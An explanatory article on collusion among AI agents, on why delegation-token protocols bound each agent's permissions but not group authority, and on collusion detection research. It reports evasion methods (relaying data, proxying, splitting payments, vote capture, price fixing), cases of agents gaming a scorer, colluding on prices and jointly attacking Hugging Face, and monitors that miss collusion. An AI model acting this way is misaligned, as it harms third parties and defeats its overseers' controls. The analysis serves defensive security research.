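# Collusion between AI agents and the limits of protocols that bound delegated authority

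## Delegated authority and how protocols narrow it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out through tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching a database, sending an email, running code or paying a bill. Companies now run several agents side by side, and one agent often hands part of its work to another, along with some of the access needed to do it. A family of protocols limits the access that agents can pass on. Each agent carries a credential that lists what it may do, and when it delegates work, it can remove permissions from that list but cannot add any.

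Such protocols limit each agent individually. In collusion, several agents cooperate to produce an effect that the system's rules forbid, and each may stay within its own limit throughout. In the 1970s, computer scientists studied whether limits on individual programs sharing an operating system add up to a limit on the group, and much of their vocabulary is still useful.

### Agents, tools and handovers

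*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, describes the tool call as a loop. The host program shows the model a set of tool definitions. The model writes a structured call, and the host executes it and returns the result to the model, which may then change its plan. The review defines a tool invocation as any request by the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something. This rightly includes harmless-looking reads, since a data leak starts with a read. The review cites a count of 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

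*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, attributes the need for delegation to the size of the tasks. An ambitious goal has to be divided into sub-tasks, and an agent can do each one itself, pass it to a sub-agent it knows well, or look for a specialist elsewhere. These options differ in cost and level of confidence. The paper also stresses that delegation transfers responsibility and access as well as work. In its framework, an agent that delegates further should pass on only the access that the sub-task requires, so that a break-in at the edge of the network does not spread.

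Take a company that has put one agent, the orchestrator, in charge of its customer accounts. The orchestrator appoints three others:

- Reader may read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company.
- Sender may email outsiders but cannot read customer records.
- Payer may pay invoices of up to $1,000.

The company does not allow customer records to be sent outside it. Dividing the work among the three appointees seems a sensible way to enforce this rule, since none of them can both read a record and send it out.

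### The attenuation rule and its proof

A principal is a person, organisation or program that can hold permissions and answer for their use. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals of an agent system in five layers: the human user, the operator who configures the system, the orchestrator, its sub-agents, and the tools. A permission is a request that the system will accept directly from a given agent. Delegation occurs when a principal passes some of its permissions to another agent to act on its behalf. The principal usually passes these permissions in a capability token, an unforgeable credential that specifies what its holder may do. The verifier is the component that checks the token and then accepts or refuses the request.

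Write S(t) for the set of requests that token t allows. The attenuation rule governs every handover:

S(child) ⊆ S(parent)

A set is a subset of itself, so a child token may match its parent exactly. It may not exceed it.

In a chain of tokens t₀, t₁, …, tₙ, t₀ comes from the original issuer and each later token derives from the one before. We can show by induction that S(tₙ) ⊆ S(t₀), however long the chain. With no handovers (n = 0), the two sets are the same. Suppose that S(tₖ) ⊆ S(t₀) after k handovers. By the rule, S(tₖ₊₁) ⊆ S(tₖ), so any request that tₖ₊₁ allows is one that tₖ allows, and therefore one that t₀ allows.

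*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) states the same result for skills, the add-on modules that agents install, and correctly calls the proof immediate. The proof concerns sets defined on paper, but the company wants to know which requests will actually go through. Applying the proof to that question requires two assumptions.

One requirement is unforgeability, which means that nobody can get a valid token except by receiving it from the issuer or deriving it from a token they hold. Bhardwaj, following a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn, allows a program to come by a capability in four ways: holding it from the start, creating the thing it refers to, receiving it from the program's own creator, or being introduced to it by someone who already has it. Forgery would be a fifth way. If Sender could write itself a new root token for the customer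 database, the sequence of inclusions would still hold but would no longer limit what Sender can reach.

The other is complete mediation, which means that every protected action passes the verifier. Suppose the customer database also accepts an old administrator password, and the password sits in a configuration file that Sender can open. Sender can then read the records even though every token is valid. This is why Surapani and colleagues want a check at each tool call instead of one broad credential at start-up. Bhardwaj's runtime theorem likewise depends on checking every action against the skill's declared permissions. The theorem specifies what a future sandbox must do to be correct. The released tool, SkillFortify, analyses a skill's code before installation and does not intercept its actions afterwards.

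Under both assumptions, an agent that holds only tₙ cannot get a request outside S(t₀) accepted. An agent that holds several tokens can make any request that at least one of them allows.

Under this rule, an orchestrator that derives its appointees' tokens from its own can pass on only the permissions it holds. It must therefore hold permission to read records, email outsiders and pay invoices all at once, even though these permissions are divided among its three appointees.

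### How tokens carry the limits

OAuth, the established standard, lets an application act for a user with tokens from an authorization server, and it leaves the narrowing of authority to that server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020) defines an extension in which a service sends the server the token it has received and gets back a new one for the next service down the line. The new token can show that A is acting for B (delegation) or make A indistinguishable from B (impersonation). The server's policy determines whether the new token has a narrower scope than the old one, and the exchange does not tightly link the two tokens. A delegation token can contain a nested record of earlier actors, but a service must ignore those actors when it decides on access.

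The server takes part in every handover, which is slow for agents that call tools in quick succession. Whoever receives the last token also cannot confirm from the token alone that S(child) ⊆ S(parent) held at each step. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, add that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating a delegation path across successive exchanges.

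Macaroons let the holder do the narrowing. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, designed them at Google and two universities as credentials to which anyone can add conditions, known as caveats. The construction relies on nested message authentication codes, which are short checksums that only someone with the right key can compute. The issuer computes the first code with a secret root key. Each new caveat gets a code of its own, with the previous code serving as the key, and the holder passes on only the latest one. A later holder can thus add "amount at most $1,000" but cannot strip it off again, because that would mean recovering a code that the holder never saw. The verifier starts from the root key, recomputes the whole series and enforces every caveat. A request has to satisfy all of them, so the new set is the old set cut down by one more condition:

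S(child) = S(parent) ∩ {requests that satisfy the new caveat}

An intersection is always a subset. Attenuation comes free with the format, and the verifier has no need to compare one token with another.

The drawback of macaroons is their shared secret. *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) points out that every verifier of a macaroon holds the key that mints macaroons. Biscuit, a token for systems made of many small services, uses public-key signatures instead, so any service can validate a token using only public information. Holders narrow a token's authority by appending blocks of checks written in a logic language, and a request must pass every check in every block. Biscuit is working software, and the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts the project, lists a version 6.0.0 from June 2025.

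Since mid-2026, several authors have proposed token chains designed for agents in drafts for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that standardises internet protocols. The most detailed is *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026). *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes a similar scheme from Huawei. The September text of *Agent Delegation Chain* combines narrowing permissions with limited depth and expiry times that can only move earlier. None of these drafts is a standard yet, and Niyikiza's is an individual submission without formal standing at the IETF.

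In a three-hop chain under Niyikiza's rules, Payer could bring in a Helper to settle a single supplier's bills.

| Hop | Signed by | New holder | What the token allows | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authorization server | Orchestrator | Read records; send email; pay invoices up to $5,000, any supplier | 60 minutes |
| 2 | Orchestrator | Payer | Pay invoices up to $1,000, any supplier | 30 minutes |
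| 3 | Payer | Helper | Pay invoices up to $200, Northgate Paper only | 10 minutes |

To pay a bill, Helper presents all three tokens and signs the call, including the tool's name and the arguments, with its own private key. The verifier first checks the signature on the server's token against a public key it already trusts. Then, for each parent and child token in the chain, it checks that the parent's holder signed the child, that the child contains a hash (a digital fingerprint) of that parent, that the child expires no later than the parent, and that the child's tools and limits are within the parent's. Finally, it compares the call with the last token, which allows a payment of $150 to Northgate Paper but not one of $250. The verifier tests the attenuation rule at every link, so the scheme doesn't rely on agents to obey it. If Helper writes itself a fourth token with a limit of $900,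 the verifier will refuse the chain because $900 exceeds the $200 limit, even though the signature is genuine.

That test is harder to carry out than the one-line rule suggests, because a tool's arguments can take infinitely many values and the verifier can't list both sets and compare them. Instead, it applies rules for each type of limit. A numeric range must lie inside the parent's range, and a list of permitted values must be a subset of the parent's list. If the parent restricts a tool's arguments, the child must name exactly the same arguments, which is why "any supplier" already appears in the first two rows of the table. The verifier must refuse if it doesn't recognise a type of limit. Niyikiza calls this comparison the novel part of the design and reports that its formal verification is still in progress. Any mistake is more likely to be in the code that compares limits than in the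 induction proof, which is not in dispute.

The $1,000 limit applies only to individual calls. Niyikiza states that the tokens do not restrict how often an agent makes a permitted call, or in what order, so Payer's token would let it pay ten invoices of $1,000 each.

An agent that delegates authority also keeps its own. On the working group's mailing list, a reviewer who signs as Neil objected that parent tokens remain valid after a child token is derived, and asked what would stop the last agent in the chain from replaying the root token to the agents above it. The replay would fail at the verifier, because a call needs a signature from the key named in the last token presented, and the last agent doesn't have the orchestrator's key. But Neil was asking about replay to other agents, which don't have to run the verifier's checks when they accept a token.

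### Permission and authority

Writers on tokens, including Niyikiza, tend to use "authority" for whatever a token allows. An older usage distinguishes authority from permission, and this distinction is essential to understanding collusion. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro define permission as what a program may do to the objects it can access directly, and authority as every effect it can bring about, either directly or through permitted interactions with other programs.

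Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference between permission and authority with two programs, Alice and Bob. Alice has permission to read the password file on a Unix computer and is allowed to send messages to Bob, who has no permission to read the file. If she sends him copies of the text, she acts as his proxy, and he can in effect read the file. He has gained authority over it without gaining permission. Miller and Shapiro adapt this distinction from Bishop and Snyder, who in 1979 separated de jure transfer from de facto transfer. In a de jure transfer Bob receives the right itself and can then open the file on his own, while in a de facto transfer he receives only the contents and depends on Alice for the next copy.

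Even a single program can run with far more authority than its task needs. Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp` receives the names of two files as text and has to open them itself, so it must run with access to every file that its user might name. With `cat`, the user's shell opens the two files and passes them to the command, which needs no other access. An agent can likewise run on all of its user's credentials or on a token for the task at hand. Passing a resource together with the permission to use it also helps protect against the confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into using its own permission for somebody else.

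A verifier can look up permissions, but authority is harder to establish because it depends on behaviour. Bob's access to the file depends partly on who may talk to whom and partly on what Alice chooses to send. An analyst who knows only the arrangement of permissions has to assume that every program relays whatever it can. The analysis can then rule out access where no path exists, but otherwise it shows only that access is possible. Miller and Shapiro think this is too pessimistic. Taking into account how some programs behave gives tighter bounds, and much of their paper shows small, well-understood programs limiting what large untrusted ones can do. This works when the program is short and the analyst can read its code. If Alice is a language model, her code reveals very little about what she will pass on, so the analyst can mostly conclude only that Bob might get access.

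A guarantee that programs can never gain certain access is useful where it is available. In Miller and Shapiro's model, all access derives from earlier access, so two unconnected groups of programs can never become connected. (The model leaves out covert channels, which are unintended ways of passing information.) But Reader and Sender are already connected through the orchestrator, to which both report, and a team of agents that could not exchange results would be of little use to the company.

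Suppose Reader looks up a customer's record, as its token allows, and passes the text to Sender, either directly or in a report that the orchestrator forwards. Sender then emails the text to an outsider, as its own token allows. The verifier is right to accept both the lookup and the email, yet Sender has sent a customer record out of the company without ever having permission to read one. No token was broader than its parent, so the induction proof still holds, but it bounds each agent's permissions, not the authority agents gain by passing data to each other.

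## What counts as collusion, and what preventing it would mean

Collusion is cooperation towards a forbidden effect. To decide whether Reader and Sender colluded over the customer's record, we need to know which agents acted together and which effect the company's rules forbid. We call the set of agents that act together the coalition, C, and the forbidden effect φ. Here C is {Reader, Sender}, and φ is "a customer record has left the company".

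Cooperation between agents is collusion only if it has a forbidden effect. Otherwise it is the teamwork the company wanted from them. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models in markets where each firm chooses how much to produce, cites a classification that separates collusion from miscoordination and conflict. Agents that miscoordinate or fight cooperate too little, whereas colluding agents do more harm to everyone else the better they cooperate.

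The definition leaves out secrecy, intention and gain, which most people would associate with collusion. Foxabbott and colleagues also dropped secrecy and intention in a 2023 workshop paper, because the harm is the same without them and because they did not want to assume that software has intentions. They kept gain, so under their definition agents collude if they jointly benefit at a victim's expense. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) object that this requires knowing each agent's utility, and it isn't clear that language models have coherent utilities. They ask only whether the agents took actions that the platform's operator counts as harmful. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) likewise use "colluding" for a pattern of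 behaviour and its effects, with no claim about intent.

"Cooperation towards an effect" need not involve intention. Rose and colleagues suggest testing for it causally, by removing the communication between the agents and seeing whether the harmful actions stop. This requires rerunning the episode without the messages, which an investigator often can't do, so in their own experiments the researchers only check whether the agents communicated and then acted harmfully.

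### Four hard cases

Explicit agreement is the clearest case of collusion. If Reader sends Sender a record with a request to email it to an outsider, and Sender does so, they have colluded, whether they wrote in code or in plain English in the company's logs.

Tacit coordination involves no messages. For example, the pricing agents of two shops might watch each other's prices, find that undercutting starts a price war, and both keep their prices high. Rose and colleagues count observing another agent's past actions as communication, so this pair can meet their definition of collusion. The pair also meets the definition used here if the rules forbid the high prices themselves, but not if they forbid only agreements to charge them.

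Copies of one model can produce the same harm without watching each other. Suppose the company requires two approvals for any invoice above $1,000 and assigns the job to two copies of the same model. A forged invoice deceives both for the same reason. Rose and colleagues would not call this collusion, since the copies never communicated. They seem right, because neither decision depended on the other. The company still loses its money, and the second approval gave it much less protection than it expected.

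A proof against collusion would also cover copies of the same model that make the same mistake without coordinating. It treats a coalition as if one adversary controlled all its members. For two approvers checking a forged invoice, the proof has to show that no pair of decisions they could make would get it paid, including the same mistake made twice. Reading or blocking messages between the agents would not prevent that shared mistake.

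The last case is the confused deputy, an agent that helps because someone has tricked it. Suppose Sender is not authorized to make payments. It gives Payer an invoice with altered bank details, Payer treats the invoice as genuine, and the verifier accepts the payment because Payer's token allows it. This is not collusion, because Sender exploited Payer, but the money ends up in the same place as if Payer had knowingly helped.

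The difference matters because the confused deputy problem has a remedy that doesn't work on accomplices. The company can require whoever requests a payment to supply a token for it, and instruct Payer to use that token instead of its own. Sender has no such token, so the forged invoice goes unpaid. This protects an honest Payer from being deceived about whose permission it is using. A willing Payer would ignore the instruction and use its own token, and the verifier would receive the same call as before.

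The verifier can't tell whether an agent is colluding knowingly or has been tricked, so an analyst assessing what could go wrong has to count both cases. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) does this with a formal test for collusion, covering agents that cooperate, agents that an attacker has compromised and agents that their operator has organised badly. The test flags a group if any two distinct agents in it could combine influence and access that the operator assigned to them separately, and adding more agents to a flagged group never clears it. A flag means that the permissions make collusion possible, but it doesn't show that any has taken place.

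### Forms of collusion

Agents can combine what they hold in several ways, and a defence against one of them may be useless against the next.

| Form | Example | What reaches the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing credentials | Reader gives Sender its token and its signing key | Database queries correctly signed with Reader's key |
| Proxying | Payer knowingly pays a bill for Sender, which may not pay anyone | A payment within Payer's limit |
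| Relaying information | Reader passes the text of a record to Sender, which emails it out | A permitted query and a permitted email |
| Splitting a task | Payer and a second paying agent each pay half of an $1,800 bill | Two payments of $900, both under the $1,000 limit |
| Capturing a vote | Two of three reviewing agents agree to approve each other's requests | The two approvals that the rule requires |
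| Fixing prices | Two sellers' agents hold their prices at an agreed level | Prices that each seller is free to set |

An agent that borrows another's credentials can then act alone. With proxying, the agent that lacks the permission has to ask each time, and the helper can stop. Relaying information transfers no permission, which makes it hard for a protocol that governs only permissions to address. Capturing a vote defeats separation of duty, the rule that no single party, or too small a group, may complete a sensitive task. Companies adopt that rule because they don't trust any one party, and it fails once enough of the parties act as a single party.

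Price fixing is the form of collusion a token is least able to stop, because a seller must be allowed to set its own prices to do business. It does occur among AI agents. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a February 2026 report by Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, proposed common price levels to its rivals.

### What it means for a group to be unable

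If a system prevents collusion, then certain groups are unable to bring about certain effects. Coalition logic gives this an exact meaning, and Wang (2026), in *A Logic of Inability*, works out what follows from it. In the basic model there is a single round. Every agent picks an action, and the combination of actions determines the outcome. The formula

⟨C⟩φ

means that coalition C can ensure φ: it has a joint action that leads to φ whatever the agents outside C do. The coalition is unable to ensure φ when ¬⟨C⟩φ holds. Spelled out, for every joint action of C there is some action by the others after which φ fails.

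Reader can share a record or keep it, and Sender can forward whatever it receives or ignore it. The record leaves the company only if Reader shares it and Sender forwards it. Neither agent can ensure the leak alone, because Reader may keep the record and Sender may ignore it, but together they can. Two agents that can't ensure a leak individually may therefore be able to do so as a coalition, and Wang proves this in general with a game that has exactly this structure.

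Inability carries over from larger groups to smaller ones. If three agents cannot ensure φ together, no two of them can, since the three could always do what the two would have done. An analyst who is concerned about coalitions of up to three agents therefore only has to check the groups of exactly three.

But being unable to ensure a leak is a weak kind of safety. If the verifier is added to the game as a player that can accept or refuse Sender's email, then by the definition even Reader and Sender together cannot ensure the leak, because the verifier might refuse. In practice the verifier follows its rules and accepts the email, so the leak can still happen.

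Even when one side can't guarantee an outcome, the other side may be unable to guarantee preventing it. Suppose Sender can leak a record through either of two mailboxes, and an auditor has time to inspect only one. Neither can be sure of succeeding, because the auditor may or may not inspect the mailbox that Sender uses. Wang proves this with the game of matching pennies, which has the same structure, and warns that showing that a system can't guarantee harm is not a complete safety guarantee.

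Prevention needs a stronger statement. Write R for everyone outside the coalition, including the verifier. Then we want

⟨R⟩¬φ

so that the rest of the system has one course of action that keeps φ from happening, whatever the coalition does. This implies ¬⟨C⟩φ. If both sides could force their way, the outcome would have to satisfy φ and ¬φ at once. The mailbox example shows that the implication doesn't run the other way.

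The stronger statement is trivially true in the company's case, because the verifier can refuse all of Sender's emails. But the company appointed Sender to send emails, so it wants a policy that stops customer records from leaving and lets through every legitimate email. The verifier can achieve the first by refusing everything and the second by accepting everything, but it doesn't follow that a single policy can achieve both. Wang gives a small example of an agent that can ensure either of two goals but not both.

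The model is deliberately simple. It has one step, whereas a real leak takes several, and it does not distinguish attacks that no coalition could carry out from attacks that would take too much computing time. Many results about delegation and confinement need richer models.

### Four aims and five kinds of "hard"

A company that can't prevent collusion can try to detect it, so that someone can step in. It can also deter collusion, which leaves the agents able to collude but makes it a bad choice for them. This only works if they respond to incentives. And it can limit the damage, for example by keeping Payer's payments small and its token short-lived, so that even a successful coalition gains little.

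Prevention requires a proof that covers every joint action of the coalition, while detection is judged by its error rates. An investigator usually doesn't know which group of agents to suspect, and n agents can form 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more, which is more than a million for 20 agents. Rose and colleagues tested detectors that read the models' internal activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing its answer. On a card game in which the colluders disguised their signals, the best detector for each of four models scored between 0.99 and 1.00, where 1 means that every colluding run ranks above every honest one and 0.5 is chance. Claude Sonnet, reading only the transcripts, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs even with examples to guide it.

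The researchers had instructed those agents to collude. The detectors worked only partially on agents that began colluding without instructions, which was a harder and more realistic test. In one such environment, the agents openly mentioned the coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes.

"Provably hard" is just as ambiguous as "stopping collusion". It can mean any of the following:

- Impossible: no system that meets certain stated conditions can have the property we want. A system that breaks one of the conditions may escape the result.
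- Undecidable: no algorithm can give the right yes-or-no answer for every system. Some algorithm may still answer correctly for all the systems that a particular company would ever build.
- Intractable: an algorithm exists, but its running time grows too fast to be of use, for instance by doubling with every agent added.
- Undetectable under assumptions: an observer with stated powers cannot tell collusion from innocent behaviour, as long as some further assumption holds, often one about cryptography.
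- Incompatible with another goal: we could have the property, at the price of something else we need, as when the verifier blocks every email.

No single theorem covers all of these, and a result about one aim often has little bearing on another. Even if no verifier can tell whose wishes Payer is carrying out, the company can cap what Payer spends. Even if no algorithm can decide for every possible system whether a dangerous coalition exists, a company with four agents and fixed permissions may be able to check its own system quickly. Undetectable messages are a serious problem for a monitor, but a limit on payments works despite them.

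Some difficulties have not yet been proved in any of these senses. Rose and colleagues know of no test that is best at detecting every possible colluding group, and they think it likely that none exists, but they haven't proved it. Even if they did, several quite good tests could still exist.

### The Colosseum audit

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of whether AI agents collude without being instructed to. It ran 19 language models through team tasks with a known best result. The agents took the roles of hospital departments scheduling patients and sharing supplies, software engineers dividing up tickets, or colleagues arranging meetings. They first exchanged several rounds of messages and then acted through tools.

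In the main experiment, two agents in each team shared a channel that the others could not read. The researchers gave the pair either ordinary cooperative instructions or instructions to maximise their own combined reward. A control team had only the public channel. For each model, the researchers did two runs from each of ten random starting points.

They looked for collusion in the agents' actions and messages. For actions, they computed each agent's regret, the extra reward it could have earned by choosing differently while everyone else's choices stayed the same. The pair's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's, so it rises when the pair does well relative to the others. For messages, another language model, GPT-5.4, read the conversations and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

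| | Models whose pair gained an advantage over the control | Models whose message score rose by at least 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Private channel, ordinary instructions | 57.89% (11 of 19) | 10.53% (2 of 19) |
| Private channel, told to maximise the pair's reward | 78.95% (15 of 19) | 78.95% (15 of 19) |

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models have a propensity to collude without prompting once they have a private channel. The count in the first row only weakly supports this. It includes any rise above the control, however small. If the channel had no effect and each model were independently as likely to show a rise as a fall, 11 or more of the 19 would still show a rise about a third of the time. The chance of 15 or more doing so is about 1%, so the evidence that models collude when told to is much stronger.

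It is also doubtful whether the uninstructed pairs did anything forbidden. In a sample message, one agent claims a task that suits it and proposes that the two avoid duplicating each other's work. Teammates who can talk privately will often do slightly better than those who can't. The researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk. They also report that the uninstructed pairs disturbed the team's work less than the instructed ones.

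The audit is more convincing on how agents' messages relate to their actions. Across the 19 models, the two measures were weakly and negatively correlated (−0.24 with ordinary instructions, −0.14 with the instruction to collude). Some agents planned to collude in their messages and then chose harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage without writing anything that the judging model flagged as suspicious. A monitor that reads only messages would raise false alarms about the first group and miss the second.

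The damage a coalition did depended heavily on which agents were in it. In the hospital, one agent controlled the distribution of shared supplies. When the researchers told a coalition that included this agent to damage the team's result at the coalition's own expense, regret for the whole team rose to between 0.16 and 0.3 on a normalised scale, from a benign baseline of 0.04 to 0.09. Coalitions of ordinary departments, which had the same instructions but fewer actions open to them, reached 0.13 to 0.2 with GPT models and only 0.07 with Kimi K2. This is some evidence that narrow permissions limit the damage from collusion even where they don't prevent it.

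### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

The largest known case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software, not studying collusion. The test used weaker safeguards than OpenAI applies to its public products. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off virtual computers), intending to keep them isolated from one another.

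Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. Their figures are approximate, though the scale is not in doubt, because their data lacked a small share of the messages and they relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand long transcripts. They describe these agents as often unreliable.

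Many of the agents that turned to the board had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents wanted to fool the automated scorer, and Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how it worked. But the check the agents were trying to get around did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so the attack did not improve their scores.

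A definition of collusion based on gain would have trouble with this case. No agent was worse off, as Rose and colleagues point out, and none was obviously better off. The victim was a company outside the test. The case clearly counts as collusion under the definition used here, because several hundred agents cooperated to enter systems they had no permission to enter.

Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information for the rest, and the group reached milestones that its members could not have reached alone. One agent acted as coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all assignments. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. Coordination was still far from perfect. OpenAI quotes an agent complaining that others kept blocking its work and had ignored requests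 to pause. Treating such a coalition as one adversary exaggerates how well it was organised, but a proof has to make that assumption because the next coalition may be better organised.

Some of the agents were somewhere between accomplices and confused deputies. OpenAI reports that they did not consistently distrust goals from their peers. One agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted a "GO" on the board, with a six-minute deadline. Nobody had deceived the first agent about whose systems these were, so it needed a reason to refuse a peer, and the remedy for confused deputies would not have helped.

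The incident does not test attenuating tokens, because the agents also exploited software flaws and used credentials they found exposed on the internet, so the two assumptions behind the induction proof, unforgeability and complete mediation, did not hold. It does bear directly on isolation, because the agents communicated through an internal service they needed for ordinary work, and posting on it took no permission beyond the minimum required for that work. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, nobody had explicitly designed the service to isolate its users from one another.

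OpenAI was slow to notice. The first message dates from 12 May, during training, and an internal team saw some of the activity later that month. The security team rebuilt the service after an outage in early July and incidentally erased the board, without knowing what it had been for. Agents had the board running again by 8 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July, a day after an internal security alert. Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

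OpenAI had assumed its agents would work alone because it had not given them a way to talk to each other. An analyst deciding which coalitions are possible should start with every service the agents can both write to and read from, whatever its purpose.

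## Why a permitted agent can always act for one that is not

Suppose the company has set up its tokens perfectly. Sender has no permission to read customer records, nobody can forge a token, and the verifier checks every lookup. Sender can still ask Reader to look up a record. The question is whether a verifier could refuse that lookup and still let Reader do its job. To answer it, call the agent that lacks the permission A, the agent that has it B, and the request r.

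1. B may make request r.
2. A and B can communicate, or they agreed beforehand what B would do.
3. The verifier receives the same credentials, the same request and the same history whether B acts for itself or for A.

It follows that the verifier must either accept r when A is behind it or refuse r when B needs it for legitimate work.

Let O(s) be everything the verifier observes in situation s, and let D be the rule by which it decides. Suppose B acts for itself in s and for A in s′. By premise 3, O(s) = O(s′), so D(O(s)) = D(O(s′)). *Beyond Proof of Possession* (Gallo, 2026) states this for any authorization policy that decides from a fixed set of observations. The inference involves no cryptography, so a faster computer or a better signature scheme would not change it. Random refusals don't help either, because the chance of refusal would be the same in both situations.

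Suppose the orchestrator asks Reader why a customer was billed twice, and Reader looks up the customer's record. Now suppose Sender asks Reader for the same record so that it can email it to an outsider. In both cases, the database's verifier receives Reader's token, a valid signature and a query for that customer. If it refuses the second lookup, it must also refuse the first, and Reader can't be used for billing questions.

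The roles can also be reversed. Reader may not email outsiders, but Sender can email them on Reader's behalf. Premise 3 is weaker here because the request includes the text of the email, and a filter might recognise a customer record in it, at least until the two agents reword it.

The argument shows a conflict between two goals, not an absolute impossibility. A gains only what B could already do. For example, Payer can pay a bill for Sender, but not one above $1,000. A protocol can do better than this only if its designer makes one of the premises false.

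### Granting less

The company can shrink B's grant until it contains nothing useful to A. This can work completely for payments. Suppose Payer's token covers one payment of $150 against one Northgate Paper invoice, and the payment service refuses a second use. Even if Payer colludes, it can make only the payment the company wanted.

Narrowing the grant works less well for reading. Even if Reader's token covers only the record behind one billing complaint, Reader still receives that record and can copy the text to Sender without making another request. A narrower grant exposes fewer records, but those Reader needs for its work remain at risk.

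Narrow grants are also hard to write for AI agents. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, point out that conventional software specifies in advance how it will do a task, while an agent works this out as it goes. The minimum permissions it needs therefore change during the task. The agent can ask its user for each new permission, but Bucci and colleagues expect the user to start clicking OK without much thought and eventually grant far too much.

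### Removing the link

Security researchers have argued about premise 2 for decades in the context of capability systems, where a program's access consists of the unforgeable references it holds. Critics said that nothing could stop one program from passing its references to another. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, traces this criticism to a 1984 paper by Boebert.

Boebert's example has two levels of secrecy, and information may flow up but not down. Alice works at the lower level, which has a memory segment called Low, and Bob works at the upper level, which has one called High. Alice may read Low and write to both segments. Bob may read both but write only to High. Alice stores her capability to write to Low in Low. Bob reads that capability, which lets him copy secrets from High into Low, where Alice can read them.

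Karger wrote in 1988 of a "fundamental inability to solve the confinement problem", the problem of preventing a program from passing information or authority to anyone outside a permitted set. Wallach and others objected in 1997 that two programs able to exchange references can share their capabilities without the system's involvement.

Miller and colleagues reply that Boebert's attack works only if Bob can receive a capability wherever he can receive data. Nearly all capability systems treat the two as different operations. If Bob may read data but not capabilities from Low, he can't pick up the capability Alice left there, and the attack fails.

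They also identify a more general restriction, which they call access-controlled delegation channels. Alice can pass on a capability only in a message, and she can send messages only to programs for which she already holds a capability. To keep a permission from Bob, the system's owner must ensure that no program with that permission can reach him, directly or through others. The owner can check this on a diagram of which programs hold references to which. The reply is sound and refutes the claim that capability systems in general cannot confine anything.

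But Miller and colleagues accept the criticism for systems in which capabilities work like keys that a holder can copy for anyone. Their example is SPKI (Simple Public Key Infrastructure), a 1990s scheme of signed certificates that carry permissions. Holders can also copy Macaroons and Biscuits. These tokens are data, so an agent that can send text to another agent can send it a token.

A company could restore the missing restriction by keeping secrets away from its agents. Bucci and colleagues outline an "agent policy enforcer", an ordinary program without AI that holds the secrets and uses them on the agent's behalf, so Reader would have no token to give away. In the extreme version, the agent can communicate with other agents and services only through the enforcer, which can block dangerous requests. So far this is only a suggestion for a prototype.

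Proxying, however, doesn't require Reader to give its token away. In the repaired version of Boebert's example, Bob never gains a capability to write to Low, but his secrets stay safe from Alice because he has no way to send data down to her. If he had one, he could read High and send her the contents. Wallach and his co-authors were describing programs that can communicate. Miller and colleagues answer that this ability may be missing or restricted, but they don't claim that programs free to communicate can be kept from helping each other.

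For some pairs of agents, cutting the link is acceptable. An agent that analyses payroll data, for example, may never need to pass information to one that sends email. But Reader and Sender are also linked through the orchestrator, which needs Reader's findings to instruct Sender.

Even complete separation leaves prior agreements in place. Sender needs the text of a record, so it depends on some channel from Reader. But if Payer was originally instructed to favour a supplier, that supplier needs no channel to get its bills paid first.

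The company must also know what links an agent has to begin with. Miller and Shapiro compare a confined program to a pocket calculator from an untrusted manufacturer. The customer can safely type in financial data because no wires come out of the box. Miller and Shapiro achieve the same effect in software by having the customer start the program and supply all its connections. If the manufacturer instead offers the calculator as a service already running on its website, the customer can't tell what else it is connected to, and Miller and Shapiro don't claim to confine it. An agent hired from an outside supplier is usually a service of this kind.

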